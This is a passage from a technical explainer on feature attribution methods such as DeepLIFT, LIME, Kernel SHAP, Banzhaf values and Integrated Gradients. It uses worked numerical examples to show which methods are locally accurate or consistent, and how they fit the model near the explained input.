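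It fails on the same two trees. Suppose the true outcomes match each model's outputs exactly, and measure error as the mean squared difference. For model A, predicting the average of 20 for everyone gives an error of 1,200. The fever split reduces it to 800 and the cough splits reduce it to 0, so the gain is 400 for fever and 800 for cough. For model B, the error starts at 1,425. The cough split reduces it to 800 and the fever splits reduce it to 0. Cough's gain therefore falls from 800 to 625, while fever's rises from 400 to 800.

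To check this against the definition of consistency, let v(S) be the reduction in error from knowing the features in S. Knowing cough alone reduces the error by 400 in model A and 625 in model B. Knowing cough in addition to fever reduces it by another 800 in model A and 1,025 in model B. Cough therefore contributes more in model B in both contexts, yet its gain falls, which violates consistency. The Shapley value of v rises from 600 to 825 for cough and stays at 600 for fever. Gain does satisfy the global counterpart of local accuracy, because the gains add up to the total reduction in error.

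Another common score counts how many splits use each feature. Both trees have one split at the root and two below it, so cough's count falls from 2 in model A to 1 in model B. The counts do not add up to the model's prediction or to the reduction in its error, so this score has neither property.

Lundberg and colleagues also compared global scores in simulations where only some of 200 features affected the outcome. Average Shapley values identified more of the relevant features than gain did, both for single trees and for ensembles of ten. Lundberg and colleagues suggest consistency as a possible reason. But Shapley values also beat permutation importance, which is the increase in error when one feature's values are shuffled across the dataset. They count permutation importance as consistent too, so consistency cannot be the whole explanation.

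### DeepLIFT

Methods for neural networks can have the same weakness as Saabas values. DeepLIFT compares the activity of every unit in a network at the explained input with its activity at the baseline. It then works backwards from the output, giving each step a multiplier that states how much the output of that step changes per unit of change in its input:

- For a weighted connection, the multiplier is the weight.
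- For a nonlinear unit, a rule called Rescale sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

To find a feature's attribution, we multiply the multipliers along each path from the feature to the output, add up these products, and multiply the sum by the feature's change from the baseline. The contributions to each unit add up to that unit's change, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the baseline output.

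Lundberg and Lee infer from their uniqueness theorem that DeepLIFT is inconsistent. That theorem leaves out symmetry, which DeepLIFT lacks, so the claim needs an example. Take two networks, each with one unit that outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f′(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 3)

When we explain the input (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0), each network outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Both networks therefore have the same value function as the model x₁x₂, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5.

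In the network f, the weighted sum goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½ and each feature receives 0.5. In f′, the sum goes from −3 to 1, so the multiplier is ¼. Feature 1 receives 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and feature 2 receives 0.25. Feature 2's attribution has halved even though its marginal contributions are the same. If we multiply the output of f′ by 1.1, adding feature 2 after feature 1 raises the output by more than it did in f, but feature 2's attribution is only 0.275, down from 0.5.

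A defender of DeepLIFT could reply that f and f′ differ for inputs between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 1), for instance, f outputs 0.5 and f′ outputs 0. Integrated Gradients, which does use those inputs, also gives 0.75 and 0.25 for f′. But DeepLIFT can also disagree with itself about a single function. Consider

max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ − 1) and max(0, max(0, 3x₁ − 1) − x₂)

These formulas agree whenever x₂ is not negative, because they reduce to the same expression if 3x₁ is at least 1 and both give 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with the same baseline, Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for a network built like the first formula. For a network built like the second, it gives (2, −1), because the inner unit goes from 0 to 2, the final sum goes from 0 to 1 and the final multiplier is 1. The Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5) for both.

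DeepLIFT's alternative rule, RevealCancel, separates positive from negative contributions to a unit and averages over the two orders in which they can be added. This fixes the second example, giving (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. It doesn't help with f and f′, because every contribution there is positive, so the two rules give the same attributions.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output f(x), calls it relevance, and passes it backwards one layer at a time. In the basic rule, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to the unit's weighted sum:

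share of input i = Rⱼ × xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to j, and the sum runs over all inputs to j. The shares add up to Rⱼ, so no relevance is lost and the relevances of the input features sum to f(x).

For the network f above, both inputs add 1 to the sum and each receives half of the output. In f′ they add 3 and 1, so they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The method therefore violates consistency in the same way as DeepLIFT.

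The rule's total can also be wrong, because it divides all of f(x) among the features, while local accuracy requires dividing f(x) minus the baseline output. The two amounts are equal only if the baseline output is zero. For example, in the models x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 1, again at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), each feature adds exactly 1 in every context. The rule gives each feature 1 in the first model but 1.5 in the second, because it also divides the constant between them. The second model's total is then 3, although its output has risen by only 2 from its baseline of 1.

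Some implementations include the constant in the denominator and assign it a share of the relevance. This gives the right answer for x₁ + x₂ + 1, but for the network f it gives each feature 1, for a total of 2 when the output is 1. Another variant adds a small number to the denominator because the basic rule is unstable when the sum is close to zero. Some relevance is then lost at each layer, so the total is only approximately right.

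Sarpong and Commey add that some versions of the method give relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. This can happen when constants enter the hidden units. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ + 1, another computes x₂ + 1, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always x₁. At (1, 1) the hidden units equal 3 and 2, so they receive relevances of 3 and −2. The first passes 1.5 to each feature, and the second passes −2 to feature 2. Feature 1 ends up with 1.5 and feature 2 with −0.5.

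### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest explanation method removes each feature in turn and records how far the output falls. For images this is called occlusion: the analyst covers one patch, runs the model again and compares the outputs. If N is the set of all features, then

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Occlusion gives each feature its marginal contribution when every other feature is already present, so it is consistent for the same reason as attribution with a fixed feature order. Sarpong and Commey do not list occlusion as consistent in their table of methods and properties, although their formula for it satisfies their definition of consistency.

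The totals, however, can be too high or too low. In an AND model such as x₁x₂, removing either feature alone reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each receives 1 and the total is 2. In an OR model, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is present, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both receive 0 and the explanation accounts for none of the output.

With two features, removing each one from the full input gives attributions whose total is wrong by exactly the interaction, s. Each feature receives v({i}) + s when v(∅) = 0, so the total includes the interaction twice. The interaction is 1 in the AND model and −1 in the OR model. Adding each feature on its own to the baseline omits the interaction, which gives totals of 0 for AND and 2 for OR. The average of the two methods is the Shapley value when there are two features, but not in general when there are more.

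In the fever and cough models, removing cough lowers the output by 40 in model A and by 45 in model B, so cough's attribution rises, as consistency requires. Fever receives 40 in both. Local accuracy fails because the attributions total 80 and 85, while the differences to explain are 60 and 65. Permutation importance has the same fault at the level of the dataset. Shuffling either symptom in model A adds 1,600 to the error on average, so the two importances total 3,200, while the error without any features is only 1,200.

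The OR case is more serious in practice. If an email contains two phrases and either is enough for a spam filter to reject it, removing only one leaves the decision unchanged. Both phrases receive zero, and a reader might conclude that the filter ignored them.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is another consistent rule from game theory. It averages a feature's marginal contributions with the same weight for every set of other features:

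βᵢ = (1 / 2^(M−1)) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over the 2^(M−1) sets that do not contain i. We can think of it as the average effect of adding feature i when each other feature is independently present with probability 1/2. The Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large sets, but the two rules agree when there are only two features.

The Banzhaf value is consistent because it averages a feature's marginal contributions with fixed, non-negative weights. It is also symmetric, so by Young's theorem it cannot be locally accurate in general. It first fails with three features. If a model outputs 1 only when all three are present, and 0 otherwise, each feature changes the output in one of four contexts and receives ¼, for a total of ¾ instead of 1. If the model outputs 1 when at least two are present, each feature changes the output in two of four contexts and receives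 ½, for a total of 1.5.

When features interact weakly, the gap between the sum of the Banzhaf values and the change in the model's output can be small. In the COVID-19 example, the values are −0.035 for the cough, 0.07 for the fever and 0.84 for the swab, which add up to 0.875, and the estimate changes by 0.88. With strong interactions, the gap can grow quickly with the number of features. If a model outputs 1 when all ten of its features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature receives 1/512, and the ten values add up to about 2% of the output.

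### Why rescaling does not help

Multiplying all the Banzhaf values by whatever factor makes their total correct gives a rule that is symmetric and, unless the original total is zero, locally accurate. This rule still differs from the Shapley value, so we should expect it to be inconsistent.

We compare three models in which all four features are present. The variable zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing.

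| Model | Output | Total before rescaling | Factor | Feature 1 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = z₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v = z₁ + z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 7/4 | 8/7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| v = 1.1z₁ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

In the second model, features 2, 3 and 4 each change the output in two of eight contexts, so each has a Banzhaf value of ¼. Adding feature 1's value of 1 gives a total of 7/4. The output is 2, so the scaling factor is 2 ÷ (7/4) = 8/7. Feature 1's attribution rises from 1 in the first model to 8/7 in the second, even though it adds exactly 1 in every context of both.

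Feature 1 adds 1 in every context in the second model and 1.1 in the third, but its attribution falls from about 1.14 to 1.1. Its Shapley values in the three models are 1, 1 and 1.1.

The scaling factor depends on the contributions of all the features, so a change elsewhere in the model can change feature 1's attribution. One-at-a-time removal has the same problem. In the second model, it gives every feature 1, for a total of 4. Rescaling the total to 2 reduces feature 1's attribution to ½, as does subtracting an equal amount from each feature. In the OR model, rescaling is impossible because the total is zero. The Tennessee Valley cost method, under which power's charge fell after an overrun, also uses this kind of repair.

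Rescaling attributions by a positive factor doesn't change the ranking of features within one model. Someone who needs only a ranking can therefore use the Banzhaf value without rescaling it, since it is symmetric and consistent. But dividing a 20-point difference in risk among the features requires attributions that add up to 20 points.

### Comparison of the methods

The table leaves out two common methods. Integrated Gradients is locally accurate, but its consistency depends on how we define greater influence for continuous inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near the input being explained, and Lundberg and Lee conclude that its usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

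| Method | Locally accurate? | Consistent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Cough rises from 30 to 35 |
| Saabas | Yes | No | Cough falls from 40 to 25 |
| Gain | Yes, for the total reduction in error | No | Cough falls from 800 to 625 |
| Split count | No | No | Cough falls from 2 to 1 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | Feature 2 gets 0.5 or 0.25 for the same value function |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (basic rule) | Only if the baseline output is zero | No | Each feature gets 1 in x₁ + x₂ but 1.5 in x₁ + x₂ + 1 |
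| One-at-a-time removal | No | Yes | Total of 2 for AND and 0 for OR, when both outputs are 1 |
| Banzhaf value | No | Yes | Total of ¾ for a three-way AND |
| Rescaled Banzhaf value | Yes, unless the original total is zero | No | Feature 1 falls from 1.14 to 1.1 as its effect rises from 1 to 1.1 |

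## Does matching the output at an input mean matching the model near it?

No, local accuracy constrains an explanation only at the baseline and the explained input, and the model can do anything elsewhere. With one feature, local accuracy alone fixes the attribution. Take the model f(x) = 7x − 6x², with a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 1. The output goes from 0 to 1, so the attribution must be +1. The slope of f is 7 − 12x, which is −5 at x = 1, so a reader might wrongly conclude from the positive attribution that raising x raises the output. Raising x to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.44, and lowering x to 0.9 raises it to 1.44.

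Every locally accurate method gives +1 here, and consistency doesn't change this because it only compares one model with another. The attribution is the change in output as the input goes from 0 to 1, while the slope is the rate of change at 1.

The slope at an input can also be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss the model f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. The output stays at 1 for every x above 1, so the slope at 2 is zero. But the output at x = 0 is 0, so a locally accurate attribution with that baseline gives x the full 1.

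### How LIME fits a model near the input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, aims for local fidelity, a close match to the model near the explained input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat this as an essential requirement for an explanation. LIME works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or missing, such as the words in a document or the patches of an image.
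2. Create many variants of the input by removing random parts, and run the model on each.
3. Give each variant z the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by weighted regression, which minimises the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z′))² plus a penalty for complexity.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise. Finding the exact best K parts takes too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, then refits the weights by least squares.

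Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A linear model that only roughly matches the classifier can still reveal a problem like this.

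Nothing in the regression forces g to equal f(x) at the explained input, which is just one data point among many. Take the AND model x₁x₂ again, give all four combinations of present and missing features equal weight, and leave out the penalty. The best fit is

g = −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2

At the explained input, g gives 0.75, but the model outputs 1. The slopes of an equally weighted fit are the Banzhaf values. Here they add up to the right total, so the whole error comes from the intercept. For a three-way AND, each slope is ¼, the intercept is −¼, and g gives only 0.5 at the explained input.

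Would a narrower neighbourhood fix this? Suppose each missing feature multiplies a combination's weight by w, which is how LIME's kernel behaves if D is the Euclidean distance between the lists of ones and zeros. With p = 1/(1 + w), the best fit for the two-feature AND model is

g = −p² + pz₁ + pz₂

If w = ¼, then p = 0.8 and g gives 0.96 at the input. As w approaches 0, g approaches the correct value of 1 there. But each slope also approaches 1, the attribution that one-at-a-time removal gives, so the attributions approach a total of 2. The intercept approaches −1, although the real baseline output is 0. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore improves the match at the input but makes the total of the attributions less accurate.

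LIME's limit on the number of parts is enough to violate consistency as well. If K = 1, LIME explains the model z₁ + 0.9z₂ by giving feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 0. If the model changes to z₁ + 2z₂, LIME keeps only feature 2, and feature 1's attribution falls to 0 even though feature 1 still adds exactly 1 in every context. Without the limit, and with the weights wᵏ for k missing features, each slope is an average of the feature's marginal contributions with fixed, non-negative weights, so this version is consistent, though it is not locally accurate.

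### The cost of exact agreement

We can require the fitted line to match the model at particular points and see how much worse it fits overall. The table shows the results for the AND model, with all four input combinations weighted equally.

| Where g must match the model | Best fit | g at the input | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2 | 0.75 | 1/4 |
| At the input | −1/3 + 2z₁/3 + 2z₂/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
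| At the input and the baseline | z₁/2 + z₂/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last row, the Shapley explanation, has twice the squared error of the unrestricted fit. Each added requirement leaves fewer lines to choose from, so the smallest possible error cannot fall.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, observed the same effect on real models. They require each explanation to equal f(x) at the explained input, which they call anchoring, and to use at most k nonzero weights. The explanation doesn't have to match the baseline output. LIME, which is not anchored, sometimes had a lower fidelity error (the average squared gap between explanation and model over nearby inputs). Koriche and colleagues attribute this to LIME not having to equal f(x) at the explained input.

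Anchoring does help limit another kind of error. A reader would expect the model's outputs to be close to f(x) at nearby inputs where the explanation gives the same value as at x. Koriche and colleagues call the average squared difference between those outputs and f(x) the relevance error. If the explanation is anchored, its value at all these inputs is f(x), so the relevance error is the fidelity error averaged over these inputs only. It can't exceed the overall fidelity error divided by the probability of drawing such an input.

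That probability has a simple lower limit. Koriche and colleagues use features with two possible values and draw nearby inputs by letting each feature keep its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). (Here a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood, the opposite of LIME's σ.) Any input that agrees with x on the k features in the explanation gets the same value as x, so

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error

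With σ = 3 and k = 4, each feature changes about 5% of the time, and the relevance error is at most 1.21 times the fidelity error. In the experiments, anchored explanations had a lower relevance error than LIME's across different values of k and σ and different numbers of samples. Koriche and colleagues designed their methods to reduce relevance error, so this comparison favours their methods, just as comparing fidelity error favours LIME.

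### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses a particular set of weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values this way. For a combination with |z′| of the M features present, the weight is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of combinations with that many features present. The table compares this Shapley kernel with a LIME-style kernel for four features, with w = ¼.

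| Features missing | LIME-style kernel | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the explained input) | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 4 (the baseline) | 1/256 | Infinite |

The denominator is zero when no features are present and when all of them are, which makes both weights infinite. Any error at either point would outweigh all other errors combined, so the fitted linear model must match both points exactly. This gives φ₀ = v(∅) and makes φ₀ plus the attributions equal f(x), which is local accuracy. In practice, software imposes these two equations directly and fits the remaining combinations with their finite weights. For the AND model, the equations require φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The two single-feature combinations have equal weight, so giving each feature 0.5 minimizes the error.

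The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so it doesn't give more weight to combinations near the explained input than to those far from it. With 15 features, a combination with only one feature present gets a weight of 1/15, the same as one with only one missing, while a combination with seven present gets 1/25,740. The regression must match the model exactly at two points, with all features present and with all missing, and these are as far apart as two combinations can be.

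### Can an attribution add up and also describe the model nearby?

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that an explanation with one number per feature cannot, in general, do both. Their result covers piecewise-linear models, which include neural networks built from units of the form max(0, ·). Such a model divides the space of inputs into regions, and in each region it computes f(x) = w·x + b for some weights w and constant b. A saliency map is a list of D numbers, one for each of D features. Srinivas and Fleuret define two properties for it:

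- **Weak dependence:** within a region, the map is the same for every input and depends only on that region's w and b.
- **Completeness:** some fixed rule recovers f(x) from the map and x. In the version with a baseline, a rule recovers f(x) minus the baseline output from the two inputs and their maps.

The slopes of the model satisfy weak dependence. Completeness is looser than local accuracy because its rule doesn't have to be addition. Requiring addition would conflict with weak dependence. For f(x) = 2x with a baseline of 0, a locally accurate attribution is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, even though both inputs are in the same region. Completeness also allows a map that gives the slope, 2, at both inputs, with the rule "multiply by x".

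The proof uses the fact that a linear function of D features takes D + 1 numbers to specify (D weights and a constant), while the map has only D numbers. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map. Their outputs differ at some input x in the region, so the rule would have to return two different outputs from the same map and the same x. For example, 2x and 2x + 5 both have a slope of 2, but at x = 1 they output 2 and 7.

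Subtracting the baseline output removes the constant only if the input and the baseline lie in regions with the same constant. This happens when both lie in one region, or when the model has no constants. In those cases the properties are compatible. The proof also needs the map to vary continuously with w and b, an assumption Srinivas and Fleuret don't state. Without it, a map of D numbers could encode D + 1 numbers by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does this.

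They illustrate the conflict by applying Integrated Gradients, with baseline (0, 0), to a model that outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

The model is three times as sensitive to feature 1 as to feature 2 at all three inputs, but Integrated Gradients gives feature 2 the larger attribution at the first input and gives the features equal attributions at the second. Shapley values that set missing features to 0 would split the output equally at every input, because the model outputs 0 whenever only one feature is present. Srinivas and Fleuret call such results counter-intuitive, but they are wrong only if we read them as sensitivities. Integrated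 Gradients uses the gradients along the whole straight path from the baseline, and for the input (1.5, 1.5), two thirds of that path lies in the region where feature 2 has the larger weight.

Their solution is to give credit to the network's constants as well as its input features. For a network with constants bⱼ and units of the form max(0, ·),

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

Srinivas and Fleuret use the term full-gradients for the slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ together with the constants' credits. For the network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), each feature contributes 1 and the constant contributes −1, for a total of 1. At (2, 1), the contributions are 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 2. The slopes and the constant's credit are the same wherever x₁ + x₂ is above 1, so weak dependence holds, and the total exactly equals the output. DeepLIFT gives the constant no credit, so at (1, 1) it splits the −1 between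 the features, leaving each with 0.5.

The list of credits is much longer, though, since every unit in a network can have its own constant. The list also depends on how the network is built. For example, x and (x + 1) − 1 are the same function, but only the second has constants to credit. Srinivas and Fleuret combine the credits into a single image for display and acknowledge that this image, like any saliency map, can't have both properties.

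### Every explanation has its own neighbourhood

Slopes and locally accurate attributions disagree partly because they differ on what counts as near. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to f over some neighbourhood of x. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes. Five of them are listed here.

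| Method | Neighbourhood | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Combinations of present and missing features, with more weight near x | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | The same combinations, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Plain gradient | x plus random noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |

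For f(x) = 7x − 6x² at x = 1, the average slope between 0 and 1 is +1, which is the Integrated Gradients attribution. The plain gradient is −5. SmoothGrad also gives −5, because the slope changes at a constant rate and noise on either side of x cancels out. The value +1 is the best answer for the interval from 0 to 1, and −5 is the best answer for the area immediately around x = 1.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. This is because, by the definition of d, every linear model has an error of at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

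In the one-feature example, d is 0.75 for inputs from 0 to 1, with error measured as the absolute gap. The line g(x) = x, whose slope is the attribution +1, matches f at both ends of this range but is off by 1.5 in the middle. The tangent to f at x = 1 has the right slope there but is off by 6 at x = 0.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests because it doesn't establish how far from x the bad neighbourhood is. It therefore doesn't rule out an explanation that fits well everywhere a user cares about. It does imply that "the most faithful explanation" is undefined until someone specifies the neighbourhood. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey likewise treat the distribution of perturbed inputs as a modelling choice that researchers should report.

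Han and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They explained 100 predictions, changed the features that each method ranked as least important, and measured how much the output changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a related method did best when those features were replaced with zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when small random noise was added instead.

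They recommend SmoothGrad and similar methods for continuous data because these methods recover a linear model's weights exactly. The other methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This multiplication is a defect if the goal is to copy the model, but local accuracy requires it when the baseline is zero.

### Measurements of local fidelity

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, measured both kinds of agreement for LIME and Kernel SHAP. For local fidelity, they added random noise to the features of x and checked how well the explanation predicted the model's class at the resulting points. They scored this with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For agreement at x itself, which they call local concordance, they cut each explanation to its K most important features, then subtracted the gap between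 g(x) and f(x) from 1.

In a worked example from Amparore and colleagues, a random forest uses 10 features to predict whether a person frequently consumes caffeine, and its output for one person is 0.72. They gave each method 5,000 samples, repeated each explanation 50 times and kept four features.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |

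SHAP matched the output better at x, and LIME matched the model better around it. SHAP's concordance is below 1 only because the explanation leaves out six features. With just the four largest attributions, the total is 0.67 instead of 0.72. Software that shows only the top features can restore local accuracy by adding one entry for all the others.

SHAP's low fidelity is harder to interpret. To test SHAP at new feature values, Amparore and colleagues divided each attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline value and used the result as a slope. For 7x − 6x², the same calculation gives a slope of +1 at x = 1, where the real slope is −5. SHAP was not fitted to predict the effects of small changes in feature values, whereas LIME was fitted to the same kind of neighbourhood used in the test. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that their fidelity measure could favour LIME. The result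 shows that a locally accurate explanation can be a poor guide to nearby outputs, but it comes from one person's data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

They also compared six types of model on 100 people from the same dataset. LIME achieved high fidelity for linear models, logistic regression and random forests. Fidelity was very poor with either method for a neural network and a support vector machine. Giving up local accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good local fit. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to x, and suggested reporting the estimated fit with the explanation.

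Recent studies measure fidelity in different ways, so their scores are not directly comparable. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius of x and reports the typical size of the error. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and negative if the explanation predicts worse than a constant. Over all eight combinations of features in a three-way AND, the equally weighted fit has an R² of 0.43 and the Shapley explanation has an R² of −0.90. The Shapley explanation is exact at the input and the baseline, but when one feature is missing, it predicts 2/3 and the model outputs 0.

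*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports higher fidelity for LIME than for SHAP on all six models at the smallest level of feature removal. The largest gap was 0.984 against 0.839, for a neural network, and the smallest was 0.622 against 0.620. At the largest level of removal, the two methods' scores were within 0.001 of each other for every model. These scores depend on which features are removed, so they partly reflect how each method ranks the features. Errors at randomly drawn inputs near x would be stronger evidence about the fit there.

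To know how the model behaves near x, a user needs a stated region as well as a set of numbers. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) defines a local explanation as a region around x paired with a simple model meant to approximate f there. Even an exact slope is not enough without the region. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) proves that if we know only that a model is differentiable, learning its slope at x does not reduce the complexity of the set of functions it could be. The slope can become informative if the developer also attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of x.

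## What counts as greater influence when inputs are continuous?

A continuous feature can take any value between its baseline value and its value in the explained input. We can measure its influence by how much the output changes when the feature jumps from one value to the other, or by the model's slope at every point in between. Each measure gives a different version of consistency. Baseline Shapley satisfies both versions, while Integrated Gradients satisfies only the one based on slopes. Both methods are locally accurate.

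Demand monotonicity is a separate requirement that compares two inputs to the same model. If a model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature's value must not lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley meets this requirement, but Integrated Gradients does not.

### How the two methods work

Baseline Shapley uses a baseline input b. For each set S of known features, it gives those features their values in x and the missing features their values in b, then runs the model on the result to get v(S). The attributions are the Shapley values of v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) named the method in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. With two features, it uses the model's outputs at the four corners of a rectangle, and with M features, at the 2^M corners of a box. Like any Shapley value, it is locally accurate.

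Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method follows the straight line from b to x, changing all the features at once. It averages each feature's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

Here t goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of f in feature i with the other features held fixed.

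Local accuracy follows from the chain rule. Over a tiny step dt, feature i moves by (xᵢ − bᵢ)dt and changes f by that distance times the slope of f with respect to feature i. Adding these changes over all the features gives the total change in f during the step, and adding up the steps gives f(x) − f(b).

Both methods come from cost sharing. In that setting, xᵢ is the quantity of product i that customers order, f is the total cost of production and the baseline is zero. Economists call the first method Shapley–Shubik and the second Aumann–Shapley.

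Integrated Gradients requires the slopes to exist along almost all of the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The two features are equal at every point on the line, so the function has no slope in either one there. Baseline Shapley still gives each feature 0.5. Cost-sharing theory can also handle kinks. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, proved that exactly one method satisfies a standard set of axioms for piecewise-linear cost functions.

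### Two models with the same corners

The models x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ both output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners of the unit square. When both are explained at (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0), each feature therefore has the same marginal contributions in both models, so consistency over subsets requires it to have the same attribution in both. Baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each feature in both models.

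On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal t. In x₁x₂, the slope of each feature is the value of the other, so

φ₁ = φ₂ = ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2

In x₁²x₂, the slopes are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², so

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

φ₂ = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3

Integrated Gradients therefore violates consistency over subsets. Feature 2's attribution can also fall while its contribution rises. In the model 1.2x₁²x₂, adding feature 2 after feature 1 raises the output by 1.2, compared with 1 in x₁x₂, but feature 2's attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

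Sundararajan and Najmi relate Baseline Shapley to Integrated Gradients by dividing each feature's move from baseline to input into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate feature, and computing the Shapley values of all the steps. With m = 1, this is Baseline Shapley. As m grows, random orderings of the steps trace paths that stay closer to the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth model the attributions approach Integrated Gradients.

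For x₁²x₂, each step of feature 2 is equally likely to come after 0, 1, ..., m steps of feature 1. Averaging x₁² over these cases gives feature 2 a total of 1/3 + 1/(6m).

| Steps per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| No limit (Integrated Gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

For a product of powers measured from the baseline, Integrated Gradients credits each feature in proportion to its exponent, so in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ feature 1 gets 100/101 of the output. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the unequal split is fairer and call the equal one naive, given how the function is built.

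But exponents depend on how the developer encodes the features. Suppose a model computes r²h, which is proportional to a cylinder's volume, from the radius r and height h. Against a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the radius two thirds of the output. If the developer supplies the squared radius as the input instead, the model becomes a product of two features and each gets half, although the output for every cylinder is the same. Baseline Shapley gives half to each feature in both versions because the outputs at the corners have not changed. A change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not affect Integrated Gradients, but a nonlinear change, such as squaring or taking a logarithm, can.

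### Consistency over slopes

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a version of consistency that uses slopes. Take two models, f and f′, and suppose that

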